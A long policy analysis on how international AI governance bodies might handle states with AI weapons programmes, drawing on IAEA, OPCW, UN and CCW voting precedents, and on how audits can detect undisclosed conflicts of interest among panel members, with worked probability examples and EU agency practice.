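- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer promised a treaty.
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), exhausted negotiators insisted the deal was better than nothing.

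Excluding Russia and the United States might not have saved the treaty mandate. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, and under consensus any of them could have blocked a decision. A two-thirds voting rule would probably have helped more, because it would have required 86 of the 128 parties, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, although some of those were only open to the idea. The group's worldwide count is more lopsided, with 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, so the opponents could have declined to join.

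### What costs a state its vote

The most routine way for a state to lose a vote at the UN is to fall behind on its dues. Article 19 of the UN Charter takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two years of contributions. On the day in February 2026 when the Assembly appointed the AI panel, it also noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). This rule is easy to apply because it needs only a calculation. Rules about weapons need a judgement, and international bodies have based it on different things:

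| Rule or case | What it depends on | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the nuclear agency's board | Advanced nuclear technology | Gains a seat |
| American proposal for that board, 2004 | Being under investigation | None, because members never adopted it |
| Syria in the chemical weapons body, 2021 | Breach of the treaty | Lost its vote |
| Russia in the chemical weapons body, 2023 | An election | Lost its council seat but kept its vote in the full conference |
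| Article 27(3) of the UN Charter | Being a party to a dispute | Must abstain, but rarely does |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Refusal to accept the ban | Can observe but not vote |

None of the precedents denies a state a vote solely because it possesses weapons. Even the World Health Organization, which refuses to engage with arms makers, gives a vote to governments that buy from them.

### The nuclear agency

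The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has none of the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. The General Conference of all members elects another 22. Each governor has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. The test concerns atomic technology in general, but countries with nuclear weapons pass it easily. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India have all held seats under it.

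The founders wanted help from the countries that had nuclear material and knowledge. An American draft of 1955 proposed a board of 16: five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and contributors, and six for elected members. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the objections that followed. Burma feared a "monopoly" on the board, and India warned of a colonial situation as bad as any before. Egypt wanted countries that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. Belgium, then a principal producer, argued that there would be no agency without the producers.

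Supporters of compute owners make the same argument for AI that Belgium made, and Belgium largely succeeded. The arrangement has proved hard to change. In 1984 members agreed to add a seat for China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb 20 years earlier, but a 1999 amendment on the elected seats had still not taken effect in 2026. An AI body should therefore expect to keep its initial rule for decades.

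Politics has overridden the technology test at least once. In 1977 the board gave the African seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, whose nuclear industry was more advanced, largely in protest at apartheid. South Africa was secretly developing nuclear weapons at the time, and losing the seat evidently did not stop the programme. It built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990, after its security situation and its politics had changed.

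In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that no state under investigation for proliferation violations should sit on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran had recently finished a term on the board while inspectors were investigating its undeclared nuclear work. The members never adopted the rule. There are good reasons to be wary of it, since it would exclude states before any finding of guilt, and a state's rivals may help to start an investigation. The rule would also have applied to South Korea, an American ally, when inspectors examined undeclared uranium enrichment by scientists there later in 2004.

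Bush's rule would also have missed a more serious case. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and Syria was one of the three against. In 2011 the board concluded that Syria had itself been secretly building a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The rule would still have let Syria vote in 2006, because no inspector was investigating it then, and a body that relies on investigations can exclude only states whose programmes it already suspects.

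### The chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requires members to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection. The United States and Russia had the largest declared stockpiles and kept their votes during the two decades or more it took to destroy them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets aside some seats on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council for states with large chemical industries.

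If a state fails to correct a violation by a deadline, the OPCW's conference of all members can suspend its rights, including its vote, on the council's recommendation. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for the council, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Syria remained a member, bound by all its obligations.

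The suspension stopped Syria from voting on its own case but did not lead inspectors to the missing weapons. It was still in force when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors got real cooperation only from his successors.

Russia lost its council seat in November 2023 in an ordinary election, when members chose other candidates from Eastern Europe, including Ukraine. An election is the simplest way to keep a state off a council because it doesn't require a definition of a weapons programme. But the state gets no hearing, and a majority can exclude any government it dislikes.

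An AI treaty could copy the OPCW's main procedure. States that declared weapons in a narrow, listed category would keep their votes, losing them only if they made a false declaration or failed to correct a violation. Unlike a voting ban based on declared budgets, this would not penalise states for honest reporting. It would work less well for AI than for chemical weapons, because inspectors can find traces of sarin in soil but may find no trace of a deleted program.

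### The Security Council and the nuclear ban treaty

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully. This duty, which does not cover sanctions or military action under Chapter VII, is the Charter's closest equivalent to recusal. Governments have mostly ignored it. They can call a dispute a "situation" or deny being a party to it, and no independent official decides whether they are right. In one of the last clear cases of compliance, in 1960, Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

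The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, limits voting to states that have accepted its ban. A nuclear-armed state may join if it takes its weapons out of service at once and agrees to a timetable for destroying them. States that have not joined may attend meetings as observers, as some American allies, including Germany and Norway, have done.

This condition let supporters write a complete ban, which the nuclear powers would have weakened. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty has not led to the destruction of any known warhead. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for other weapons, but this effect is much harder to measure.

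### The UN panel's non-military limit

The UN avoided these questions when it created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Resolution 79/325 limits both to the non-military domain but does not exclude states with AI weapons programmes. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, and one nominated by Russia.

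CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* treats the limit on the UN panel's scope as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums. The panel may not assess autonomous weapons. The CCW is a separate UN forum for discussing them, but any party can block rules on them there.

The limit also does not cleanly separate civilian from military matters. Suppose the panel reports that a commercial model can find weaknesses in the software that runs power stations. The finding concerns a civilian product, but it also matters to any army that plans or fears cyberattacks. A member who works for a government planning such attacks may therefore have an interest in how the panel words the finding.

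### The dispute over the Russian nominee

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. According to UNRIC, he said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest.

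The expert is Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank. In his favour, he specialises in AI regulation, ethics and governance, and he serves in a personal capacity. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General recommended him and the other members. UNRIC's summary of Ukraine's statement mentions his position and connections but no misconduct.

Ukraine's objection combines two arguments that a rule would need to separate, one about Sberbank and one about Russia's conduct in the war. Sberbank develops its own AI models, so one of its managers has an interest in the panel's findings, as a manager at Microsoft or Google does. The panel could deal with that interest through disclosure and recusal, if it had a recusal rule. A rule that excluded experts because of their government's AI weapons would remove Neznamov, but also the Americans, the Chinese and any Ukrainian expert, since Ukraine's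 army uses AI in its drones.

The United States objected more broadly. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not "cede authority" over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. China has warned against AI governance becoming a game for "the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. Governments tend to favour exclusions that would weaken their rivals, which is a reason to write the rule before anyone knows whom it will affect.

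### Rules without the United States and China

Critics of exclusion argue that rules made without the United States and China would not bind the states that matter. CSIS considers meaningful global governance difficult without the leading holder of the technology. Schwab and colleagues offer some support for this view, finding that only 22% of the provisions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. None of those jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

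States without a frontier developer have some influence through their markets. Schwab and colleagues review one argument that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could become a global baseline, because developers would find it expensive to customise a model for each market. A rival argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Either way, market influence helps little with weapons, because armies often buy from domestic suppliers and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

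The history of landmines supports both sides. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty and adopted it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines. The treaty bound its members without those three powers for almost three decades, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

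The 2026 talks between the United States and China only partly support the critics. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

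The two governments can evidently discuss military AI without a multilateral body, and an agreement between them would matter more than one between 100 states that have no such weapons. But so far they have published no commitment on military decisions that others could hold them to. In the same month, the United States had a full say in Geneva and used it to resist binding rules, so including the most powerful states does not guarantee rules that bind them.

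The effect of excluding states with AI weapons programmes depends on the body's job. A conference that drafts a ban for willing states can manage without them, as the landmine negotiators did, but an inspectorate would be unable to reach the most important data centres. *Article III* of a draft treaty on superintelligence, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore takes the opposite approach and reserves 5 of the 15 seats on an executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are all nuclear powers.

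The draft gives those five states permanent seats but no veto. With all 15 members present, eight votes would approve a surprise inspection. A quorum is ten, so the ten elected members could meet without the permanent members if all ten attended. This is a clever compromise, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections it could not block.

### Recusal, weighted votes and a civilian body

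A milder rule would let states with weapons programmes vote on civilian matters but make them abstain on military ones. The record of Article 27(3) suggests that these states should not decide for themselves which matters are military. The body's secretariat could mark the military items before each meeting, subject to a majority vote of the other members. If every member has a veto, an abstention would remove one, which could be decisive, but if a decision needs a fixed share of all members, as on the EU panel, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

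Weighted votes would let these states take part with less power. Suppose a body has 60 members and needs a two-thirds majority. Twelve members have weapons programmes and oppose a limit on autonomous weapons, while 35 of the other 48 support it. With equal votes, support is 58% (35 ÷ 60), and the limit fails. If the twelve have half a vote each, their governments would resent the change, but support rises only to 65% (35 ÷ 54), and the limit still fails. If they have no vote, support is 73% (35 ÷ 48), and the limit passes.

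The body could instead require separate majorities among states with programmes and states without them. No single government could then block a decision, but six of the 12 states with programmes could. This would reassure the military powers and might persuade some of them to join. It would also reward states for having a programme, since a vote in a group of 12 carries more weight than a vote in a group of 48. That incentive might lead governments that had denied having AI weapons to admit to them.

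A body that governed only civilian AI would not have to define a weapons programme. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators enforce its standards, much as international civil aviation authorities audit national ones. Participating states would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could limit exports of AI chips to them. The United States and China would therefore have a commercial reason to take part, regardless of their military use of AI.

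The same separation exists in aviation, where the 1944 Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. But an AI model can move from military to civilian use more easily than a fighter aircraft can, because it can be copied. A laboratory could train a model under a defence contract and later sell it to hospitals. The civilian body would need to inspect such a model before it went on sale. Otherwise, a government could keep inspectors out of any laboratory during training by moving the project to its defence ministry.

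## Audits that look for undisclosed ties

Rules on shareholdings, jobs and paid advocacy mostly depend on what members report about themselves. An audit compares those declarations with a record someone else keeps. The auditor looks up each member, confirms that the entry is for the right person, limits the search to the period the declaration covers, and lists anything the member left out.

Medicine has the best records for finding undisclosed ties, because American law makes drug and device companies report their payments to doctors. AI has no comparable database, so an auditor of an AI panel has to piece together members' ties from research papers, CVs, company announcements and tax filings, and will miss many more than an auditor in medicine would.

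### Matching declarations to payments

The American database Open Payments has collected data since August 2013. Companies that fail to report a payment to a doctor or teaching hospital risk large fines, according to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*. Lexchin (2026) notes in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* that the database had published more than 15 million records of payments and gifts worth over $10 by June 2025.

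Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, used the database to check 24 treatment guidelines from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. They searched for each guideline author by name and used specialty and location to rule out other people with the same name. Authors had declared nothing in 149 cases, and the database showed payments from the relevant period in 81 of them (54%).

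The 54% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The median total was $332 and the largest was $79,602, but 16 of the 81 totals were below $100 and might reflect just a few lunches. The study also counted authors once for every guideline they wrote, so its 188 entries represent 66 people. One panel of nine cornea specialists wrote six of the guidelines and accounted for 39 of the 81 mismatches. Some payment records may also be wrong, since companies can report a payment that the doctor declined or that went to the doctor's employer.

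Three other studies looked at different groups. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers American doctors who published on a surgical implant. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers two conferences of a surgeons' society. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* covers researchers who compared drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. The last column of the table shows how many of the people with payments declared none of them:

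| Group | People checked | Payments that counted | People with such payments | Declared none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh authors | 247 | Over $100 in total | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Eye guideline authors | 188 entries | Any in the database | 112 | 81 (72%) |
| Surgeons' conference authors | 683 | Significant | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Bowel disease authors | 283 | Relevant to the study | 116 | 15 (13%) |

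The studies that counted only significant or relevant payments found less non-disclosure. That fits the idea that people leave out ties that seem trivial or irrelevant, although the groups differ in other ways too. A Danish study that Lexchin reviews also supports this explanation. Of 318 drug-trial authors, 13% left out a tie to the trial's sponsor or the drug's maker, 25% a tie to a competitor, and 43% a tie to at least one drug company.

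Much non-disclosure may therefore reflect disagreement about which ties count. An AI panel could reduce it by naming the relevant companies and asking members to disclose every payment from them, however small. Members who left out a payment would then find it harder to argue that it didn't count.

The disclosure rate also depends on the denominator. The surgeons' study reports that 88% of authors disclosed properly, because it counts the 82 who did not against all 683 authors, most of whom had nothing significant to declare. Among authors with something significant to declare, half declared nothing. A panel deciding whether to rely on declarations needs the second figure.

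Lexchin also cites a systematic review that pooled many such comparisons and found discrepancies for 66% of authors and 81% of articles. The rate is higher for articles because an omission by any one author counts as a discrepancy for the whole article. The same would be true of a panel's report with 40 authors.

Matching is laborious even with a good database. The surgeons' study could include only 683 of 1,588 authors. Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025) audited one of the same meetings in *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, and searched Google, LinkedIn and employers' websites for the people they could not find at first. An international AI panel would be even harder to audit, because its members come from dozens of countries and many of them work outside medicine, law and other professions that require a licence number.

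### Payments after the vote

A company can also pay an adviser after the vote, too late for any declaration to include it. Science (2018) looked for such payments to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Reporter Charles Piller used Open Payments records for 2013 to 2016 to count travel, consulting and research money from the drugs' makers and their competitors. Forty of the doctors had received more than $10,000. Of those, 26 had received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million.

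In 2010, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin was on a committee that voted seven to one for Brilinta, a drug against blood clots. Brilinta's maker, AstraZeneca, and competing companies paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 from 2013 to 2016. Halperin told Science that the prospect of such payments had not influenced his recommendation, but he agreed that expecting a reward could lead people to act against the public interest.

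Companies also pay prominent specialists who have never advised the FDA, so these payments do not show that anyone was rewarding a vote. But given such payments, an adviser could reasonably expect money later, and that expectation may be enough to influence a vote even if no company promised anything. Some medical organisations ask the people who write their guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, said a ban on later payments would be thorny but was worth discussing.

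Science also looked at what the 17 highest-paid advisers had received around the time of their votes. In their own journal articles, 11 had acknowledged support from a competitor of the drug's maker, and five of those 11 had also acknowledged support from the maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties and had issued no waivers.

The advisers may have disclosed their ties to the agency. Halperin said he had disclosed the payments. When Science asked for the disclosure forms, the FDA said it could not find his, and it refused to release another adviser's on privacy grounds. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether advisers had left ties out or officials had seen them and decided they did not matter.

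### Audits of technology researchers

The early evidence on AI measures how common industry ties are, not how many people fail to declare them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The study found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding or an award from one, according to a summary in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). That count includes old grants that few panels would ask about, and it predates the boom in generative AI.

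The closest thing to a proper audit is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues. They looked for ties between four companies and the 1,210 people who wrote 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Three of the companies (Google, Meta and Microsoft) are also among the largest owners of AI computing power. The researchers mainly used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work, to see who had written papers with a company's employees or acknowledged a company's funding. They added the grants and fellowships that companies had announced, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

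A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. By that measure, 49% of the papers had an industry tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The most common tie was past collaboration, and some of the authors could fairly object that having once written a paper with a Google researcher is not a competing interest in a study of Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that a study of a competitor's product would warrant disclosure, and that general findings about social media can affect every company. They have not released their data because readers could identify the individuals in it, so nobody else can check the matches.

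The ties were concentrated among the best-known researchers. Only 21% of all authors had one, but almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals did. An AI panel that recruits the field's most prominent people may well find the same pattern among its candidates.

Journal editors resemble panel members more closely than authors do, because editors judge work on behalf of others. Of 80 academic editors who handled these papers, 34% had a tie to one of the companies, and none of those ties appeared in the published papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested their method against the editors' CVs, where available. The public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Most of the missing years involved Meta or Google.

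An audit based on public data alone can therefore miss most of the funding. It is better at identifying funded people, because the auditor has several chances to find someone who was funded for several years. If each year of funding had an independent 14% chance of appearing in the data, the audit would identify an editor with five funded years 53% of the time (1 − 0.86⁵). In practice the years are not independent, since a company that does not announce a grant in its first year probably won't announce it in the second.

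### Five authors of a policy article

Some undisclosed ties are easy for anyone to find. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not mention. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl.

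A note added to the article in October 2024 says that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and were giving only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note inadequate because it does not name the companies. A reader would still have to look up all 17 authors to learn which of them had something to lose from regulation.

Casper and colleagues opposed the article's position, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in it, but the affiliations are easy to verify. It is less clear that omitting them broke a rule, because the critics cite general standards of research ethics, not a policy the authors had agreed to follow. The same omissions would be breaches on a panel that required members to complete a declaration form.

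### The Byline Times investigation

Ahmed investigated the UN's scientific panel on AI for Byline Times, a British news outlet, and reported in September 2026 that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants" it had assessed, namely OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The alleged ties are through donors, so they are less direct than a salary or shareholding. A member whose research depends on such a donor would have a reason to protect the company only if the company's value affects how much the donor can give, or if the donor would punish an unwelcome finding.

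The first condition is realistic. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on two stock market listings. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. A researcher there may be willing to criticise an AI company and still depend on a donor whose future giving rises and falls with the value of AI companies.

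The second condition is harder to establish. Many of these donors pay for research because they worry about AI, so their influence could also lead to findings that exaggerate the danger. A tie to a donor is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show which way a member would lean.

Readers can trace one financial link without an investigation. The panel's preliminary report lists the Omidyar Network Fund among its funders, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclaimer quoted in BizPac Review's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026). BizPac Review is a partisan conservative site, but the quoted words are the Guardian's own. The disclaimer does not give the size of the investment. This link concerns the panel's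 funding and does not depend on whether any member has received a grant.

The UN's acknowledgment of conflicts of interest was not an admission that the panel's findings were biased or, necessarily, that members had broken their duty to disclose. Members may have reported the ties on their disclosure forms, but the forms are unpublished, so a journalist who discovers a tie cannot check whether the member declared it.

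### Ties that a search can miss

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call their estimates a conservative lower bound, because public data rarely reveal gifts, shareholdings, consulting or board seats. AI adds some ties of its own. Six kinds are especially likely to escape an audit:

- Computing credits give a researcher free use of a company's hardware, often with no payment to trace. Two of the authors of the social media study belong to a university centre that received such credits from Microsoft, which readers know because the authors said so.
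- Unvested equity consists of shares that a company has promised to hand over at a later date. A panel member on leave from an AI laboratory could be due millions of dollars' worth next year, and an unlisted company does not normally publish the names of its shareholders.
- Funding through intermediaries hides the original donor. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* recalls a report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The CV of someone whom the institute supports might mention only the institute.
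- Relatives' interests may be under a different surname, and few databases record who is married to whom.
- Promised jobs leave no trace until the person starts work. The FDA told Science that its advisers must disclose a prospective employer, but not payments they merely anticipate.
- Shell companies can hold shares or receive fees on a member's behalf, so that the member's own name appears nowhere.

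Tax filings can help auditors trace money that passes through intermediaries. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports that researchers who studied speakers at FDA meetings recommended checking doctors in Open Payments and organisations through their tax filings. An auditor could use the same filings to follow money from a foundation to a charity and then to a panel member, though each step takes time and some donors do not have to file.

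For the other five, the body largely depends on members' honesty. It can still ask precise questions. Someone who omits a promised job from a general statement about conflicts can claim to have misunderstood, but a false "no" to a question about job offers is much harder to explain.

### What ownership and lobbying registers cover

Ownership registers are meant to reveal who is behind a shell company, but access to them has narrowed. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened member states' registers to the general public. A later EU law gives access to journalists and others who can show a legitimate interest. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners to a register that the public could not have searched anyway. Britain's register remains public, and in November 2025 the government began phasing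 in compulsory identity checks on the people named in it.

These registers would miss many conflicts even if every entry were correct. The British and European rules generally cover people who own or control about a quarter or more of a company. A panel member with a 10% stake in a data-centre business would probably not appear in the registers, although the EU panel asks applicants to declare a voting stake above 5%.

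Lobbying registers have a different gap because they list only people and organisations that lobby, so a professor with a company grant has no reason to appear in them. They also leave out some lobbyists, depending on the country. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients, but a cloud company's own public affairs staff do not have to join it, and the American register omits anyone below its 20% threshold. An auditor can therefore treat a match as useful evidence but can conclude little from finding none.

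Payment registers are more useful, but their quality depends on who runs them. Lexchin notes that drug industry associations maintain most national databases and that many let doctors opt out. In Britain, only an estimated 55% of payments appear under the recipient's name. Australia's figures omit companies outside the main industry association and exclude meals, which companies offered at more than 90% of their events. France, Portugal and the United States require disclosure by law.

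A voluntary register set up by AI companies would probably have the same gaps as the British one. A legal duty to disclose would produce better data, but it might not reduce the payments. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of American doctors who received industry money fell, but the total paid stayed about the same, and doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more.

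Where no register exists, auditors can still search the web. *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, which examined reviews of a drug for attention disorders, used open online sources and identified financial conflicts for 23 of 44 reviews. Auditors of AI governance bodies would have to work in much the same way. They would find employers, start-ups and announced grants fairly easily, but would seldom find anything in the list above.

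### How many ties an audit would miss

Suppose 12 of a panel's 40 members have hidden ties. An audit has a 60% chance of identifying each of them and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each member who has none, perhaps because that member shares a name with somebody else. On average, the audit identifies 7.2 of the 12 members with ties, misses 4.8, and wrongly flags 1.4 of the other 28.

The chance that it finds all 12 is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. A second audit would improve this considerably if it were independent of the first, meaning that a tie missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the other. Each tie would then escape both audits only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the chance of finding all 12 would rise to 0.84¹², or about 12%. The table assumes that the panel investigates anyone whom either audit flags:

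| | One audit | Two independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| Members with ties found, out of 12 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Members with ties missed | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Innocent members flagged, out of 28 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Chance of finding all 12 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Chance of flagging at least one innocent member | 76% | 94% |

A panel can't use such an audit to certify that its members have no hidden ties. Before the audit, a randomly chosen member has a 30% chance of having a hidden tie. A member who passes a single audit still has a 15% chance (4.8 of the 31.4 members who pass).

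A panel also cannot dismiss people based on a match alone. In this example, about 84% of the flagged members have a hidden tie, but that is because hidden ties are common. If only two of the 40 members had one, the audit would flag, on average, 1.2 of them and 1.9 innocent members, so most of those flagged would be innocent. The panel should therefore show members the evidence and let them respond before it draws a conclusion.

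In AI, an audit may also find fewer than the assumed 60% of ties. If it found only 14%, the share of editors' funded years that public data revealed, it would identify 1.7 of the 12 members and flag almost as many innocent ones.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A real panel can estimate how many members have hidden ties by comparing two audits. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

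Suppose the first audit finds eight members with hidden ties, the second finds six, and four names are on both lists. The second audit found four of the eight people on the first list, which suggests that it finds about half of everyone with a hidden tie. Its six names would then be half of the total, so the total is about 12:

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different names, which leaves about two people whom neither audit found. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. If the audits had three names in common, the estimated total would be 16, and with five it would be just under 10.

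The method works only if the audits are independent. If both auditors search the same company announcements, they will find the same people and miss anyone the companies did not mention. The large overlap then makes each search look thorough, and the estimate is too low. If all six names on the second list were also on the first, the formula would give a total of eight, which implies that nobody remains to be found.

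Two auditors who work separately can still miss the same ties. Suppose 20 members have hidden ties. Ten received grants that appear in public sources, and ten hold shares through companies whose records no auditor can see. One audit finds eight of the grant recipients and the other finds six. By chance, about 4.8 names would appear in both audits, so the formula would give a total of 10 (8 × 6 ÷ 4.8). That is the right number of grant recipients, but it leaves out all ten shareholders.

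Other errors make the estimate too high. If one auditor looks mainly for grants and the other for shareholdings, their lists will share few names even if both do the job well. With two shared names, the formula would give 24. Wrongly listing innocent members also raises the estimate, because two audits will seldom make the same mistake about the same person. If one name on each list were wrong, the correct estimate would be about nine (7 × 5 ÷ 4), not 12. The panel should therefore hear from everyone on either list before calculating the estimate.

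## How exclusions are enforced: court rulings and institutional practice

When an audit or a declaration reveals a tie, somebody has to decide whether it matters and what the member may still do. The IPCC and two EU agencies, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), have made such decisions for years. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute over two of EMA's advisers.

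The dispute in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) concerned Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence that the French company D & A Pharma had applied to sell in 2018. EMA's medicines committee advised against it in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted a specially convened group of experts. One member, identified in the judgment as Expert A, was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Another, Expert B, was leading a trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. The committee again advised against Hopveus, and the European Commission refused to authorise it in July 2020.

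### What experts declare

According to EMA, Expert A had listed the individual drugs he advised on. The dispute was about disclosed ties that EMA's rules allowed.

EMA publishes every expert's declaration and CV. According to its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), EMA's system sorts declarations into three levels (direct interests, indirect interests or none), and staff then decide what the expert may do in each procedure. EFSA asks for more information than EMA, requiring experts to list five years of interests, including those of partners and dependent relatives. Experts also state what share of their yearly earnings comes from organisations with an interest in EFSA's work, and EFSA publishes that share.

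The IPCC (2024) keeps its forms confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle in which the person took part. But an AI panel should copy the form's question about non-financial support, such as equipment and facilities, which would include computing credits.

### How the agencies check

In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46 (4.9%), according to its annual report on independence, *2025* (2026). Fifteen of these experts had left out a recent job, consultancy or trial that appeared on their CV. A later check of 225 randomly chosen members produced 23 findings, 17 of which were discrepancies between a declaration and a CV or between two versions of a declaration. EMA concluded that none of the 23 had let an expert with a competing interest take part in a meeting.

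These checks compare documents that the experts supplied, so they are better at detecting careless mistakes than deliberate concealment. For example, an expert who left a consultancy off both the form and the CV would pass.

In 2025, EFSA checked the declarations of 30 randomly chosen experts and found them all complete (EFSA, 2026). This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 10% of all declarations were incomplete, a sample of 30 would still have about a 4% chance of containing none of them (0.9³⁰). EFSA also checked 28 declarations from contractors, grant recipients and individual advisers, and 14 of them omitted information such as jobs, consultancies and seats on advisory bodies. It concluded that none of the omissions amounted to a conflict of interest. Still, an AI body that hires outside evaluators should check their declarations at least as carefully as those of its members.

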